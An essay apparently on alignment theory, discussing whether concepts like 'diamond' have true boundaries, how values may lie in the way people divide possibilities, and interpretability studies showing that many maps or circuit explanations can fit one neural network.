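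A dispute that began in 2022 is about whether the word "diamond" has a true boundary. It uses the vault that Christiano and colleagues described, and a method that learns to report whether the diamond is inside. Suppose people train the method on easy cases, which they can judge perfectly. Suppose also that the method is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

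Its users could then add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again. Since no round adds a false "yes", errors never accumulate. If the users can always find a predictor whose internal calculations are useful for the next round, the process has no stopping point short of answering every case correctly. (This does not prove that it ever gets there.)

According to this argument, the result is suspicious because people adjust their concepts to suit their purposes in unfamiliar situations. A method that extended "diamond" to every possible situation would need to know those purposes, but its training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, which leaves the source of its information about values unexplained.

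One critic answered that it came from assuming a true boundary. Assuming that every case has a correct answer means assuming that someone has already completed the concept. The critic thought this was unnecessary because the method could answer "ambiguous" if, say, a machine took the diamond apart and reassembled it. A planner could then aim for a future in which the diamond is clearly safe. Another critic objected that the argument is at first limited to questions with objective answers, but its conclusion is about cases whose answers depend on human values.

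A defender of the argument replied that knowing when to stop extending a concept also takes knowledge of values. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. The method can't learn this difference from geometry.

The example shows that the method needs information about what people want from a dog. An owner who knew the facts would reject the operation at once, so the example does not show that the boundary of "healthy" is undecided. It therefore supports the demand for more information about the author better than it supports the view that there is nothing to discover. The argument's supporters looked for a formal proof that such a method is impossible and did not find one.

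### Values in the choice of states

According to a recent philosophical argument, some of a person's values lie in how she divides up the possibilities. For human beings, this conflicts with what both sides have assumed so far, that the utility function contains the whole goal and the map only has to translate it.

Imagine a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans dinner she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?". Suppose she rates four possible dinners like this:

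| | Mild | Spicy |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 2 | 6 |
| Dairy | 5 | 5 |

If she asks "meat or dairy?" and compares the average rating for each answer, she chooses dairy, by 5 to 4. If she asks "spicy or mild?" instead, she chooses spicy food, by 5.5 to 3.5, and may end up eating meat. Her ratings are the same in both cases, but the question affects what she eats.

For a robot, at least, a division of possibilities can merely reflect values that exist elsewhere. Once the designer has fixed the robot's goal, they can choose the set of states that best balances the quality of its plans against the computation required. A robot that trims a hedge maze needs to know the height of the hedges, while one that only has to find its way out can use a floor plan. If the designer lost the set of states, they could work it out again from the goal.

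Nobody could recover the woman's question from her present ratings in this way, because the question comes from values she has given up. Other influences on how people divide events also have little to do with their current goals. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. The conclusion of this argument is that such divisions are part of what people value, alongside their explicit preferences.

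If so, replacing an agent's states can change its values even if U∘φ gives every outcome the right number. The argument does not apply to an ideal agent that can compare all its options without effort, since such an agent would choose the same dinner whichever question it asked. For people, there is stronger evidence that divisions have independent causes than that they are values. The woman's present ratings do not determine whether she would call her question a leftover habit and be glad to lose it, or would want to keep it.

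### How much freedom a map can have

Experiments on artificial neural networks suggest that a good match may mean little. To understand a network, researchers often look for a map from its internal activity to the variables of a simple algorithm. They test the map by running the network on two inputs and copying the activity that supposedly represents one variable from the first run into the second. The map passes if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

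*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm matches every network that meets five conditions. The network must solve the task and be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. The possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output.

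They also trained such maps, using a second neural network whose calculations can be reversed. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the smaller ones never learned the task. The maps still fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. But accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data.

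Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes such explanations worthless. They are willing to say that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they require more of a good explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. A child who uses a general algorithm for sameness should also succeed with arrows. A map that describes how the child's mind works should predict this, while one built to fit the original examples probably won't.

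Testing translation maps on new situations would likewise expose many of those that do the old model's calculations themselves, but it would not distinguish "first bit" from "second bit". Geiger and colleagues also think the appropriate maps depend on what one wants to explain, so in their view the choice is partly discovered and partly decided.

Restricting maps to simple linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated features of a network, such as the gender of a sentence's subject and whether the verb is singular or plural. This gives the false impression that the network uses the subject's gender to choose the verb form. In another experiment, a linear map seemed to locate the step in which a language model carries the one in two-digit addition, but removing what the map had found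 reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence against the map but not proof.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations of a neural network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test all its parts. They found 85 parts, or *circuits*, that could do the whole task alone, and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They also searched for places where the network might be running one of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 that passed every test.

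As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

A goal could depend on which explanation of a network is right. For example, one can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. The goal "keep the *at least one* gate on" refers to a gate that exists only in the first algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if all of them are useful for prediction and control. This is reasonable for someone studying a network, but the choice of explanation matters to an agent if different explanations would lead it to act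 differently.

Neither experiment tested a person's values. The networks had no author whose history and reasons could favour one explanation, so the results are evidence against relying on structural matching alone, but not against the existence of a correct translation. Further tests may also distinguish some of the rival explanations, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the rival circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable.

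### Evidence that could change minds

The view that people discover the right map would gain support if people who learned the new model independently kept choosing the same map, however the options were described. They would have to agree even when the maps predict equally well and are about equally simple. Agreement across very different backgrounds would count for more, since people from one culture might agree only because of a shared upbringing. Those who think the map is decided would then have to explain what led everyone to the same one.

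The case that the choice of map is decided would be stronger if well-informed authors with the same history chose different maps and could find no mistake in each other's reasoning, or if their answers changed with the order of the options. A follower of Putnam could still say that one of them was right, since in 1750 nobody knew what "water" referred to. But chemistry eventually found the difference between H₂O and XYZ, and the follower would have to say what kind of investigation could do the same for the two hidden bits.

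One could test the argument about dinner by showing people how they divide their options. If most dropped a division as soon as they noticed that it came from values they had given up, it would look more like a habit than a value. If they defended it, a translation that removed it would take away something they care about.

Researchers could choose a restricted class of maps in advance and test it on large neural networks trained on many tasks. If usually only one map fit a network, and that map predicted behaviour on new inputs and identified parts the network needed, researchers would have better reason to expect a unique translation of a goal stated in terms of those parts. If thousands of maps fit, an agent would need information from outside the network to choose between them.
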